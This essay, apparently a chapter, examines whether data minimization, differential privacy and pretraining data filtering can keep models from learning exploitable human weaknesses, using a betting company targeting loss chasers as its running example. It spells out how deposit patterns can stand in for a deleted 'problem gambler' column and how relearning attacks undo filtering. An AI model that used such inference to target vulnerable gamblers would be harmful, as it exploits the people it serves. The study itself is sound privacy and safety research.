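A bookmaker may not even need to collect its own sample. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* describes models that predict which players will ask an operator to bar them. Frequent deposits within a session were one predictor, and the models worked reasonably well across operators and countries. The researchers suggest that new operators with no historical data could use such models to find people at risk. Their aim is to protect players, but a marketing department could also use patterns learned from another operator's customers.

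Developers can drop most of the variables they consider for a model. According to *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023), the Norwegian Tax Authority reported using only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for detecting tax errors.

### Putting a number on "necessary"

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turn the legal principle into an optimization problem. The company should keep as few entries in the table as possible, provided that the model's performance falls by no more than a set tolerance:

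minimize ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ̂; X, Y) − J(θ*; X, Y) ≤ α

X is the full table, with n rows for people and p columns for facts. Y is the list of outcomes the model should predict, such as whether each customer will deposit again within the hour. B is a grid the same size as X, and each cell contains either 1 (keep the entry) or ⊥ (remove it). ‖B‖₁ is the number of 1s in B. J is the model's average error on the full table, and α ≥ 0 is the largest increase in error the company will accept.

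The symbols θ* and θ̂ stand for two sets of model weights. Training on the full table produces θ*, and training on what remains produces θ̂:

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ), yᵢ)

xᵢ and Bᵢ are person i's rows in X and B. ⊙ combines them cell by cell, so that only the kept entries reach the model. f_θ is the model with weights θ, yᵢ is the actual outcome for person i, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Σᵢ adds the penalties for all n people.

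Because B has a separate cell for every fact about every person, the company might keep one customer's age and another's postcode. Nobody can find the best B exactly for a table of realistic size, so Ganesh and colleagues used approximate methods. On data from 11,162 customers in a bank's telemarketing campaign, they could keep 18.75% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, or 6.25% with a 5% drop.

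They also ran one algorithm five times on the bank data, aiming to keep a quarter of the entries each time. The largest overlap between any two runs was 25.51%. If that figure is the share of kept entries that the two runs had in common, it is about what two random quarters would share. Many different selections from the table seem to have been good enough, with no single core of data that was necessary.

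This approach is awkward because the company must already hold the full table to find out which parts it didn't need. An older proposal, *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021), partly avoids this problem by collecting data in small batches, retraining the model after each one, and tracking how its error falls as the data grows. The resulting error curve tends to have three phases. At first the model has too little data to work well, then each batch brings a clear improvement, and finally the curve flattens. The company stops collecting when the improvement from one more item falls below a set threshold.

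It is hard to estimate where the curve will flatten. Shanmugam and colleagues fit a separate curve to each phase, since a single curve tends to overestimate improvement. In one test on ratings of local businesses, their method stopped at 41% of the data, close to the 42% they would have chosen in hindsight. A common single-curve method stopped at 62%.

Under the stopping rule, the company never requests some people's data, whereas Ganesh and colleagues choose among entries the company already has. The stopping rule also treats all items as about equally sensitive. This is reasonable for film ratings, but a gambler's fourth deposit of the night reveals more about him than his first does.

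Despite these differences, both methods are designed to keep the model performing well. Suppose that distinguishing loss chasers from other customers helps the betting company's model predict deposits. With a small α, a dataset that satisfies the formula will normally still let the model distinguish them. Such minimization removes what the model doesn't need, so it leaves in place any useful pattern that links a sign to a weakness.

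### Does a smaller dataset expose people less?

Even if the model keeps its patterns, a smaller table might still protect individuals. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with two kinds of attack.

In a re-identification attack, someone who has a person's full record tries to find the matching row in the minimized table. The risk score is 1 if the right row always comes first in the attacker's ranking, and 0.5 if it always comes second. On 1,797 images of handwritten digits, most algorithms left the score close to 1 even when only about 20% of the data remained. Digit images differ from customer records, and risk tracked the amount of data more closely on the bank data, though there too the table could shrink without a matching fall in risk. Deleting whole columns was ineffective against this attack on both datasets, because the remaining columns could still single people out. Deleting random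 rows did reduce the risk, because an attacker can't find someone who isn't in the table.

This attacker starts with the complete original record, so the scores are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary thief could manage. The second attack, reconstruction, requires less information. The attacker fills in missing entries using averages and correlations from other people's records. The risk remained significant even in the smallest tables. This result matters more for exploitable weaknesses, because the attacker uses what other people have in common to restore a fact that the company deleted about one person. Deleting part of a personal profile therefore gives limited protection against anyone who knows the patterns in other people's records.

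Ganesh and colleagues sometimes got better results by removing the most identifying or most correlated columns first. On the digits data, this cut re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. It also helped on the bank data, but they saw no similar benefit on a set of employment records.

Making facts coarser gave a more encouraging result. In the 2023 paper, Staab and colleagues used American census data to predict whether people had jobs. They reduced the 196 possible values of 16 facts to 34 broad groups, one of which covered everyone aged 20 to 63. Ten of the facts, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary. The model's error rose by only 0.01. An attacker trying to recover the original values was wrong 23% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for someone who always guessed the most common value, so the coarse data revealed little about them.

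That is an average, and in another of their tests attackers did much better on the people they were most confident about. How the data is grouped also matters. Staab and colleagues imagine a medical test with four possible results, two of which mean that the patient needs medication. If the hospital merges those two into one group, the record still reveals who needs medication. If it instead pairs each of them with a result that doesn't call for medication, the record no longer reveals this. Both groupings discard the same amount of detail, but a company that wants to predict who needs medication will choose the first, because the second is useless for that.

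For similar reasons, their later survey calls the number of removed facts a naive measure of privacy. That number doesn't account for correlations, and a betting company's data contains many of them.

### Deleting the "problem gambler" column

Suppose the betting company has 1,000 customers, and a questionnaire has identified 100 of them as problem gamblers. The company records this in a column. It plans to send a late-night bonus offer to 100 people. Among problem gamblers, 60% would accept the offer, compared with 10% of other customers.

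If the company picks 100 customers at random, about 10 will be problem gamblers. Six of those and nine of the others will accept, for a total of 15. If it uses the column to pick the 100 problem gamblers, 60 will accept.

Now the company deletes the column but keeps the times and amounts of deposits. A model trained on earlier offers learns that people who make at least three deposits in an evening, each larger than the last, often accept. There are 100 customers who fit this description, and 90 of them are problem gamblers. This time, 54 of the problem gamblers and one of the other ten customers accept the offer.

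| How the company picks 100 customers | Problem gamblers among them | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 15 |
| From the "problem gambler" column | 100 | 60 |
| From a strong deposit pattern | 90 | 55 |
| From a weaker deposit pattern | 50 | 35 |

Real deposit logs are less revealing than the strong pattern, and algorithms that look for problem gamblers in them make many mistakes. To allow for this, in the last row of the table half of the chosen customers have no gambling problem. The offer still gets more than twice as many acceptances as it would if the customers were chosen at random.

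The company could truthfully announce that it no longer stores who has a gambling problem, while still sending its offers to nearly the same people. Its customers might even be worse off, because without that column, the company can't exclude those 100 people from a campaign. It would also struggle to notice that its model was picking them.

Deleting the deposit history as well would solve the problem, but a bookmaker can't run customers' accounts without recording what they pay in. Coarser records, such as monthly totals, would help only partly. They would hide the late-night rush of deposits, but *Online Gambling Detection Systems* lists total losses, along with deposit frequency, as critical indicators of high-risk gambling.

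### Necessary for what?

The formula represents the company's purpose with Y, the outcome the model predicts, and J, the way the company scores the model's errors. Ganesh and colleagues translate the legal purpose into a model's performance, and Shanmugam and colleagues equate it with the objective used in training. Neither method tests whether the purpose is a good one. Deposit times are necessary whether Y records which customers came to harm or which customers accepted a bonus.

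Whether the column counts as necessary also depends on how large a loss the company will tolerate. In the example, the company loses five of its 60 acceptances without the column, or about 8%. It can call the column necessary if it will tolerate a loss of only 5%, but not if it will tolerate 10%. If the column is necessary, data minimization allows the company to keep a list of problem gamblers so that it can sell to them, though the law might not accept that purpose. An app that aims to maximize the time people spend on it could make the same case for keeping data on signs of loneliness, if lonely people stay longer.

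On real data too, tolerating a slightly larger loss of performance greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, shortened the histories that recommender systems use to suggest films and songs. With EASE, a model that performs very well on such data, they needed between 49% and 67% of the histories to retain 98% of its performance, and about 98% of the histories to retain all of it. They conclude that such technical choices "effectively define what data is deemed 'necessary'", which makes data minimization hard to enforce consistently.

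The stopping rule has the same weakness. In one of Shanmugam and colleagues' tests, making the threshold five times stricter moved the ideal stopping point from 21% of the data to 96%. They also warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data. An inspector would then find that every item improved the model and that the company could justify everything it had collected.

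Some legal scholars have objected to these principles for a different reason. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) describes critics who argue that innovation depends on processing data without a purpose fixed in advance, or that minimization can't work for businesses built on large quantities of data. Biega and Finck want to keep both principles. The experiments are a good answer to the second criticism, since companies can often discard much of their data with little loss of performance. Accepting the first would be dangerous, because a company with no fixed purpose can always find one that requires knowing a customer's weaknesses.

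Minimization can exclude more information when the purpose is the customer's own. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of a chatbot prompt that would still get a good answer. For GPT-5, they achieved 85.7% redaction without making the answers worse. Someone asking how a refund works can usually leave out that their rent is due, but a company trying to sell them a voucher has a different purpose and would want that detail.

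A stricter version of minimization could limit what the remaining data reveals, whatever the company's purpose. In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) do something like this for surveillance video. They blur, mask or drop parts of the footage, train a second model to infer private attributes from what remains, and look for settings where the second model does badly but the system still detects unusual events. A regulator could similarly require a bookmaker to show that nobody can predict problem gambling from the data its marketing model receives.

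The bookmaker's harm-prevention staff would need to be exempt, because predicting problem gambling is their job. They would work with deposits timed to the minute, while the marketing model would get much coarser data, and the company would have to keep the two sets of data separate. The detailed records would still exist, so the protection would depend on enforcing that separation.

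## Does differential privacy hide human weaknesses from a model?

A bookmaker that needs deposit records to run its business can still use differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much each customer's records influence a model. It protects individuals well if engineers apply it properly, but it does little to stop a model from learning weaknesses that many people share. Its inventors designed it this way so that researchers could still learn about populations.

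### What the guarantee promises

Exact statistics can expose a person even when each one looks harmless. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, then $505,000 after it hires a 26th. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000. If the company added random noise to each average, nobody could tell whether the change came from the salary or from the noise.

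Differential privacy turns this idea into a requirement. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's records appear in only one of them. M is a computation that involves some randomness, such as training a model, and S is any set of results it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

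Differential privacy has two parameters, ε (epsilon), which is the privacy budget, and δ (delta). If δ is zero, one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 20 when ε is 3. A δ above zero allows for a small probability that the protection is weaker than this. Engineers usually try to keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

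*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains epsilon (ε) through a guessing game in which someone studies the published result and tries to tell whether a particular customer's data went into it. Suppose the guesser wrongly says yes for 5% of the people whose data the company didn't use. At an ε of 0.5, the guesser can correctly say yes for at most a little over 8% of the people whose data the company did use. At an ε of 1 the limit is about 14%, and at 3 it no longer restricts the guesser, because e³ is about 20 and 20 × 5% is 100%. Ten analyses of the same records at 0.5 each can bring the total ε to as much as 5, although more careful accounting often gives a lower figure.

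### How to train a model privately

The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Training proceeds in many small steps, and each step goes like this:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, which shows how each of the model's weights should change to reduce the error on that example.
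3. Clip the gradient. If its overall length is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by the batch size.
5. Adjust the weights according to this noisy average, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

In symbols, the noisy average is

g̃ = (1/L) · [Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

L is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient for example i, and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. N(0, σ²C²I) is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC. Clipping has to come before averaging because otherwise one unusual example could have an unlimited effect, and no fixed amount of noise would hide that effect.

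Abadi and colleagues' main contribution was a better privacy accountant, the procedure that keeps the running total. In one of their examples, training takes 10,000 steps, each uses about 1% of the data, and σ is 4. Their accountant gives an upper bound of about 1.26 on the total ε at a δ of 0.00001, whereas the best earlier method gave a bound of 9.34 with the same noise.

Under the same formula, a model can still learn traits that many people share. With σ at 4, the noise in any one direction is typically about 4C, while a single example can contribute at most C, so a detail that appears in only one record tends to get lost. The noise doesn't grow with the number of people who share a trait, so if 400 examples in the batch all push the weights the same way, they can contribute up to 400C against the same 4C of noise.

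### One person, one deposit or one page of text

Engineers have to decide how much of a person's data the guarantee covers. The standard choice, user-level privacy, covers all of it. Kifer and colleagues describe weaker versions that protect a single action or a single month of someone's activity. With action-level privacy, a bookmaker's customer could plausibly deny having made any particular deposit, but an observer might still learn that he makes a lot of them.

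Facebook used action-level privacy when it gave researchers data on how people interacted with shared links. It added enough noise to give 99% of users close to user-level privacy, because those users had taken few enough actions. The more actions a person has taken, the weaker their protection. An action-level ε of 0.001 is roughly equivalent to a user-level ε of 1 for someone with 1,000 actions, but to a user-level ε of 3 for someone with 3,000.

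Applying differential privacy to individual betting records would give the least protection to the people who need it most. A customer who chases losses places more bets and makes more deposits than most, and his guarantee weakens with each one. A bookmaker could avoid this by keeping no more than, say, 1,000 actions per customer and then applying user-level privacy to those. It would lose some information about its heaviest gamblers, including information that could help it protect them.

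Language models are usually trained with a different unit of privacy, a stretch of text. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-weight model of the same name that a Google team trained privately from the start. The guarantee, with an ε of at most 2, covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 English words. Someone who has written about her loneliness on a forum for ten years may fill hundreds of these sequences, and the guarantee applies to each one separately. Some documents also appeared in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit.

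### What is true of many people

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives a well-known example of what differential privacy leaves unprotected. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, so the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary go up. This happens whether or not she took part, because the finding doesn't depend on her data. Differential privacy ensures that taking part won't harm Mary much, but it doesn't protect her from the study's conclusions. Those conclusions can also help her, for example by prompting her to join a programme to stop smoking.

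Fioretto and colleagues defend this distinction by arguing that any accurate study would have affected Mary in the same way, so calling the effect a privacy violation would rule out accurate studies. This is a good argument when applied to medical research, but it is less reassuring when the finding is that people who deposit late at night tend to accept bonus offers, and only the marketing department uses it.

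Kifer and colleagues make the same point with Facebook Likes. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied more than 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Likes, personal details and psychological test results. Their model could predict traits such as happiness, use of addictive substances and whether someone's parents had separated from Likes alone. It distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. Kifer and colleagues explain that an analyst could in principle learn such correlations with differential privacy and then apply them to anyone whose Likes are public, including people who were never in the study. They attribute the loss of privacy to the public Likes and not to the analysis, but acknowledge that it might still feel like a privacy harm to someone who didn't know what could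 be inferred from their Likes.

Models have predicted people's personalities less well than their politics. The review *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between Kosinski and colleagues' predictions and people's test scores, and notes that the predictions were less successful for individuals. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. A lender looking for desperate customers would probably find a low income a useful clue, though it isn't the same as money worries.

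### Counting loss chasers with noise

Suppose a bookmaker has a million customers. Of the 100,000 who usually deposit late at night, 40,000 chase losses, as do 45,000 of the other 900,000. The bookmaker wants to publish these four counts under user-level differential privacy, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.

Each customer belongs to exactly one of the four groups, so adding or removing a customer changes one count by 1. A standard method is to add to each count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/ε, which here is 2. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 and exceeds 20 in either direction about once in 22,000 draws. The table shows one possible outcome, with the noise rounded.

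| Group | True count | Noise | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night depositors who chase losses | 40,000 | +3 | 40,003 |
| Late-night depositors who don't | 60,000 | −2 | 59,998 |
| Other customers who chase losses | 45,000 | −5 | 44,995 |
| Other customers who don't | 855,000 | +1 | 855,001 |

According to the published counts, 40.003% of late-night depositors chase losses, compared with 4.999% of everyone else. The true rates are 40% and 5%.

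The next week, a man who was never in the data opens an account and starts making deposits at one in the morning. The pattern raises the bookmaker's best estimate of the chance that he chases losses from 8.5%, the average for all its customers, to 40%. The guarantee has held for all of the million people it covers, but the bookmaker can still pick out the newcomer as a promising target for a bonus.

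To hide the difference between the two groups, the noise would have to be in the tens of thousands, which requires an ε of around 0.00003, more than 10,000 times smaller than 0.5. The counts would then be useless both for marketing and for staff who want to know which customers might need help. Rare weaknesses are easier to hide. If only three customers have some unusual compulsion, noise of this size makes it hard to tell whether the true number is three or zero.

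The pattern can survive even if the bookmaker never learns any customer's true answer. Fioretto and colleagues describe randomized response, a survey method from 1965. The bookmaker asks each customer whether he chases losses, and the customer flips a coin before answering. If it lands tails, he tells the truth. If it lands heads, he flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A yes doesn't prove that the customer chases losses, because it may have come from the second flip.

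Three-quarters of loss chasers will say yes, and so will a quarter of everyone else. In the example, about 45% of late-night depositors and 27.5% of the others would say yes. The bookmaker subtracts 25 percentage points from each figure and doubles the result, which gives 40% and 5% again. With this many customers, the typical error is about 0.3 percentage points for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The method provides an ε of about 1.1 for each answer, and customers don't have to trust the company with the truth.

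### Secrets from a person and secrets about a person

Computer scientists have disagreed over whether differential privacy still works when people's data are related. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the disagreement to a confusion between causation and correlation. The guarantee limits how much one person's record can change the result, but the result can still correlate strongly with facts about that person, because other people's records may carry the same information. Tschantz et al. borrow computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between "secrets from you", which you hand over as data, and "secrets about you", which others may discover without your help. Differential privacy protects only the first kind, so it doesn't protect the new customer's loss chasing, which is a secret about him.

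Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, calculate how much an observer can learn about someone in this way. If everyone's records are independent, ε also limits how far the result can shift an observer's beliefs about one person. If the database includes a woman and an identical twin whose record always matches hers, the limit rises to 2ε, and with n matching records it rises to nε. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that the limit stays within a fixed multiple of ε when correlations are weak enough.

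Although a bookmaker's customers differ, each customer's record is evidence of how late deposits relate to loss chasing. For someone who doesn't yet know that relationship, each record is therefore also evidence about every other customer. A million records together establish the pattern, though each contributes only a little.

### Why nobody can promise more

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger guarantee, under which access to a statistical database would reveal nothing about an individual that an observer couldn't have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can achieve this against an observer who may have other information.

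They use a person's height to illustrate the problem. Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can then work out Gross's exact height from the published average, even if she isn't in the database.

The proof generalizes this trick. A useful database must tell people something they couldn't have guessed, and that information can serve as the key to a coded message. Suppose nobody can guess whether a bookmaker's average stake is above or below $20. Someone who knows a customer's secret passes on a hint: "If the average stake is above $20, he has a gambling problem, and if it's below, he doesn't." The hint is useless by itself, but anyone with access to the database can decode it. Dwork and Naor do the same with longer secrets,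 using many answers from the database as the key. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, because an error-correcting code lets an observer recover the key from approximate answers.

Dwork and Naor's proof applies to every database except useless ones, such as one that returns nothing or pure noise. They admit that the observer in their proof is arguably contrived, since few people receive coded hints of this kind. But a bookmaker doesn't need a hint, because seeing when each customer makes a deposit gives it the other information it requires.

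Differential privacy avoids the impossibility result by making a relative promise: whatever an observer learns about someone, the observer would have been almost as likely to learn it without that person's data. This gives people a good reason to take part in a survey but no control over what others do with the findings.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma is a rare example of a language model trained with differential privacy. Google's team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly so. The team didn't detect any memorization in VaultGemma, whereas earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all reproduced some passages.

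The model also learned much less than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. The table compares their scores as percentages.

| Test | What it asks for | Score from guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Particular facts | About 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 |
| SocialIQA | How people act and feel in social situations | About 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 |
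| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 |

VaultGemma retained 28% of Gemma 3's above-chance score on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of trivia, but 80% on SocialIQA, which asks questions about people. This is what one would expect if private training removes details that few texts contain and keeps what millions of texts have in common.

The comparison is weak evidence, though. The two models learned from different data, so privacy may not account for all of the gap. Gemma 3 1B also scored only about 16 points above guessing on SocialIQA, which left little room for a large drop. HellaSwag fits the explanation less well, because it also depends on everyday knowledge, yet VaultGemma kept only 39% of Gemma 3 1B's margin over guessing. A proper test would train two models on the same text, one with noise and one without, and ask both about human biases.

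Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compare models' factual knowledge more fairly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles, then used another language model to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims passed, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but is about twice the size. VaultGemma had probably trained on the Wikipedia articles, but it scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that can't have seen them (39.1%).

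When the private models had failed to learn something, they made things up. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise makes a model spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The British experiments suggested that a chatbot's claims don't have to be accurate to persuade people, so private training could make a chatbot less truthful without making it less persuasive.

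Another of their experiments measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They invented countries and capitals and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at an ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even when they appeared 60 times per pass. The dataset was tiny, so these thresholds don't carry over directly to a model trained on trillions of tokens. But they suggest that private training could remove some psychology after all. A finding that appears in a handful of research papers might disappear, while the idea that people hate to lose would almost certainly remain, because it appears in so many novels and sales manuals.

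Private training also takes considerably more memory and time than ordinary training because it computes a separate gradient for every example (*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, 2026). *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for a given amount of computing power, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. More computing power sometimes barely helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest language model with downloadable weights trained privately from the start. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example in 2026, though it is far smaller than today's leading models.

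In theory, differential privacy could interfere much less with learning general patterns. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) analyses two idealized language-learning tasks and proves that (ε, δ)-privacy needn't slow the rate at which a learner improves with more data, provided that δ isn't extremely small. If engineers get closer to this result, private models will become more useful, but they will probably also get better at learning whatever ordinary models learn about people in general, including their weaknesses. The paper warns that someone might use a privacy guarantee to justify releasing a model without further review, although the guarantee doesn't address the safety of what the model writes.

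### Where the guarantee helps

Differential privacy is most useful against models that repeat what they have memorized about individuals. Fioretto and colleagues describe Scatter Lab, a South Korean company that trained a chatbot on users' messages from the country's biggest messaging service. The company had tried to remove identifying details, but the chatbot still repeated private conversations to other users.

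A betting company would run the same risk if it trained its assistant on old customer chats. One customer may have written that he has lost the rent money and that his wife doesn't know. User-level privacy with a small ε would limit the effect of his messages on the model, so they would be very unlikely to make the assistant repeat this to a stranger. Removing them later would also change almost nothing. But if many customers had written similar things, the assistant would still learn that people who hide losses from their families are often desperate to win the money back.

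The company would also need to know how the developer trained the underlying model. Adding noise only in the final stage of training protects the company's chats, but not the forum posts and other personal text that the model may have memorized in pretraining. Google's team warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

Even if every stage of training is differentially private, the guarantee doesn't cover the risk score in a bookmaker's database or what a customer types into the chat.

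## Can knowledge of human weaknesses be kept out of the training text?

Differential privacy treats all training text alike, so a model still learns whatever many pages have in common. Pretraining data filtering is more selective. A developer removes text about a chosen subject and trains the model on the rest. The strong results so far are in biology and medicine. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that filtered out psychology, so the best available evidence comes from the medical results and from research on where models learn about people.

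### How filtering works

A filtering experiment usually has five steps:

1. Researchers label some text as belonging to the unwanted subject or not, and use it to train a classifier, a small model that scores how likely other text is to belong to that subject.
2. They choose a threshold, and mark all text that scores above it.
3. They remove the marked text from the training corpus, either as whole documents or as single tokens.
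4. They train one model from scratch on what remains and another on the full corpus.
5. They test both models on the unwanted subject and on related subjects that the filtered model should still know.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more psychology documents but also removes more harmless ones. Suppose 100 documents out of 1,000 teach psychology. A high threshold might catch 60 of them and remove 20 harmless documents by mistake, while a low one might catch 95 and remove 200 harmless ones. Precision (P) is the share of removed documents that teach psychology, which is 75% for the high threshold and 32% for the low one. Recall (R) is the share of psychology documents that the filter catches, which is 60% for the high threshold and 95% for the low one. A common combined score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), is 0.67 for the high threshold and 0.48 for the low one. But the high threshold leaves 40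 psychology documents in the corpus, so a developer who worries more about missed documents than about lost text would choose the low one.

Removing single tokens allows finer cuts. Ordinary training reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token xₜ from the tokens before it. A token filter adds a switch, mₜ, to every term:

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The switch is 0 for tokens that the classifier marks and 1 for all others. The marked tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder in the context.

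### What filtering did to biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models ignorant of biology relevant to weapons, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, they also tried a weaker filter, in which a classifier checked the documents flagged by the list and kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

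When the filtered models judged each answer separately, without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the biology that the filtering targeted. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop. O'Brien and colleagues then tested tamper resistance by training the models further on the kind of text they had filtered out. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

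However, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had changed what they learned in training, but they could still use new information in the prompt.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in 2025. Its filter lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. This cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose.

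Token filtering had a much larger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After whole-document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but maintained their performance in other subjects, apart from a slight loss in biology under token filtering.

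Filtering out whole documents is imprecise because medical text is scattered across many of them. About 77% of the educational web pages in Rathi and Radford's corpus contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Removing whole pages therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still missed medical remarks on other pages.

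One worry about filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and was not noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model was mostly separating familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is an easy task. Models trained this way were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

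### Suppression during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. Because a filtered model may still learn some medicine from the text that remains, they also used some of the removed text during training, in regular steps that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

To measure tamper resistance, they trained each model further on papers from the medical database PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. The last column shows the damage to biology, measured as the increase in loss on biology questions over the unfiltered model. RMU is a method for removing knowledge after training.

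| Method | Further tokens needed to catch up | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

After suppression, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of training, or about twenty novels' worth, to relearn the medical text. That is about 20 times as many as it needed after document filtering alone. The factor was only three in the smallest models, so suppression may become more useful as models grow. But 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

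Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in one study and 0.10 million in another. The most likely explanation is that the teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, which requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, and it can probably improve at that quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style. The models and subjects also differed. Prediction may be the more relevant measure for manipulation, because a model acting as a sales assistant needs to sound like a good salesman but doesn't need to answer questions about behavioural economics.

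### Why psychology is a harder target

Medical text is fairly easy to recognise because it uses words such as "catheter" that seldom appear elsewhere, and much of it comes from journals and textbooks. Academic psychology has these features too, so a filter could probably find most papers on loss aversion. It would have more trouble with an advertisement that says "only two left at this price", which exploits the same weakness without using a technical term.

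A classifier for such text would need good examples, which are hard to label. Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024) describes searching dialogues for 175 phrases common in manipulation, such as "You are too sensitive" and "I know your manager," and also training a model to find manipulative dialogues. A friend can say either phrase innocently, and both also appear in advice to people whose partners manipulate them. A filter built on such phrases would remove that advice along with the abuse.

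When Rathi and Radford added random mistakes to their medical labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold for removing text can make up for a poor classifier, because a large enough model can relearn harmless subjects from the remaining text. However, it also reduces the model's general ability somewhat. With psychology, the text at risk of removal would include much of the fiction and conversation from which a model learns to write.

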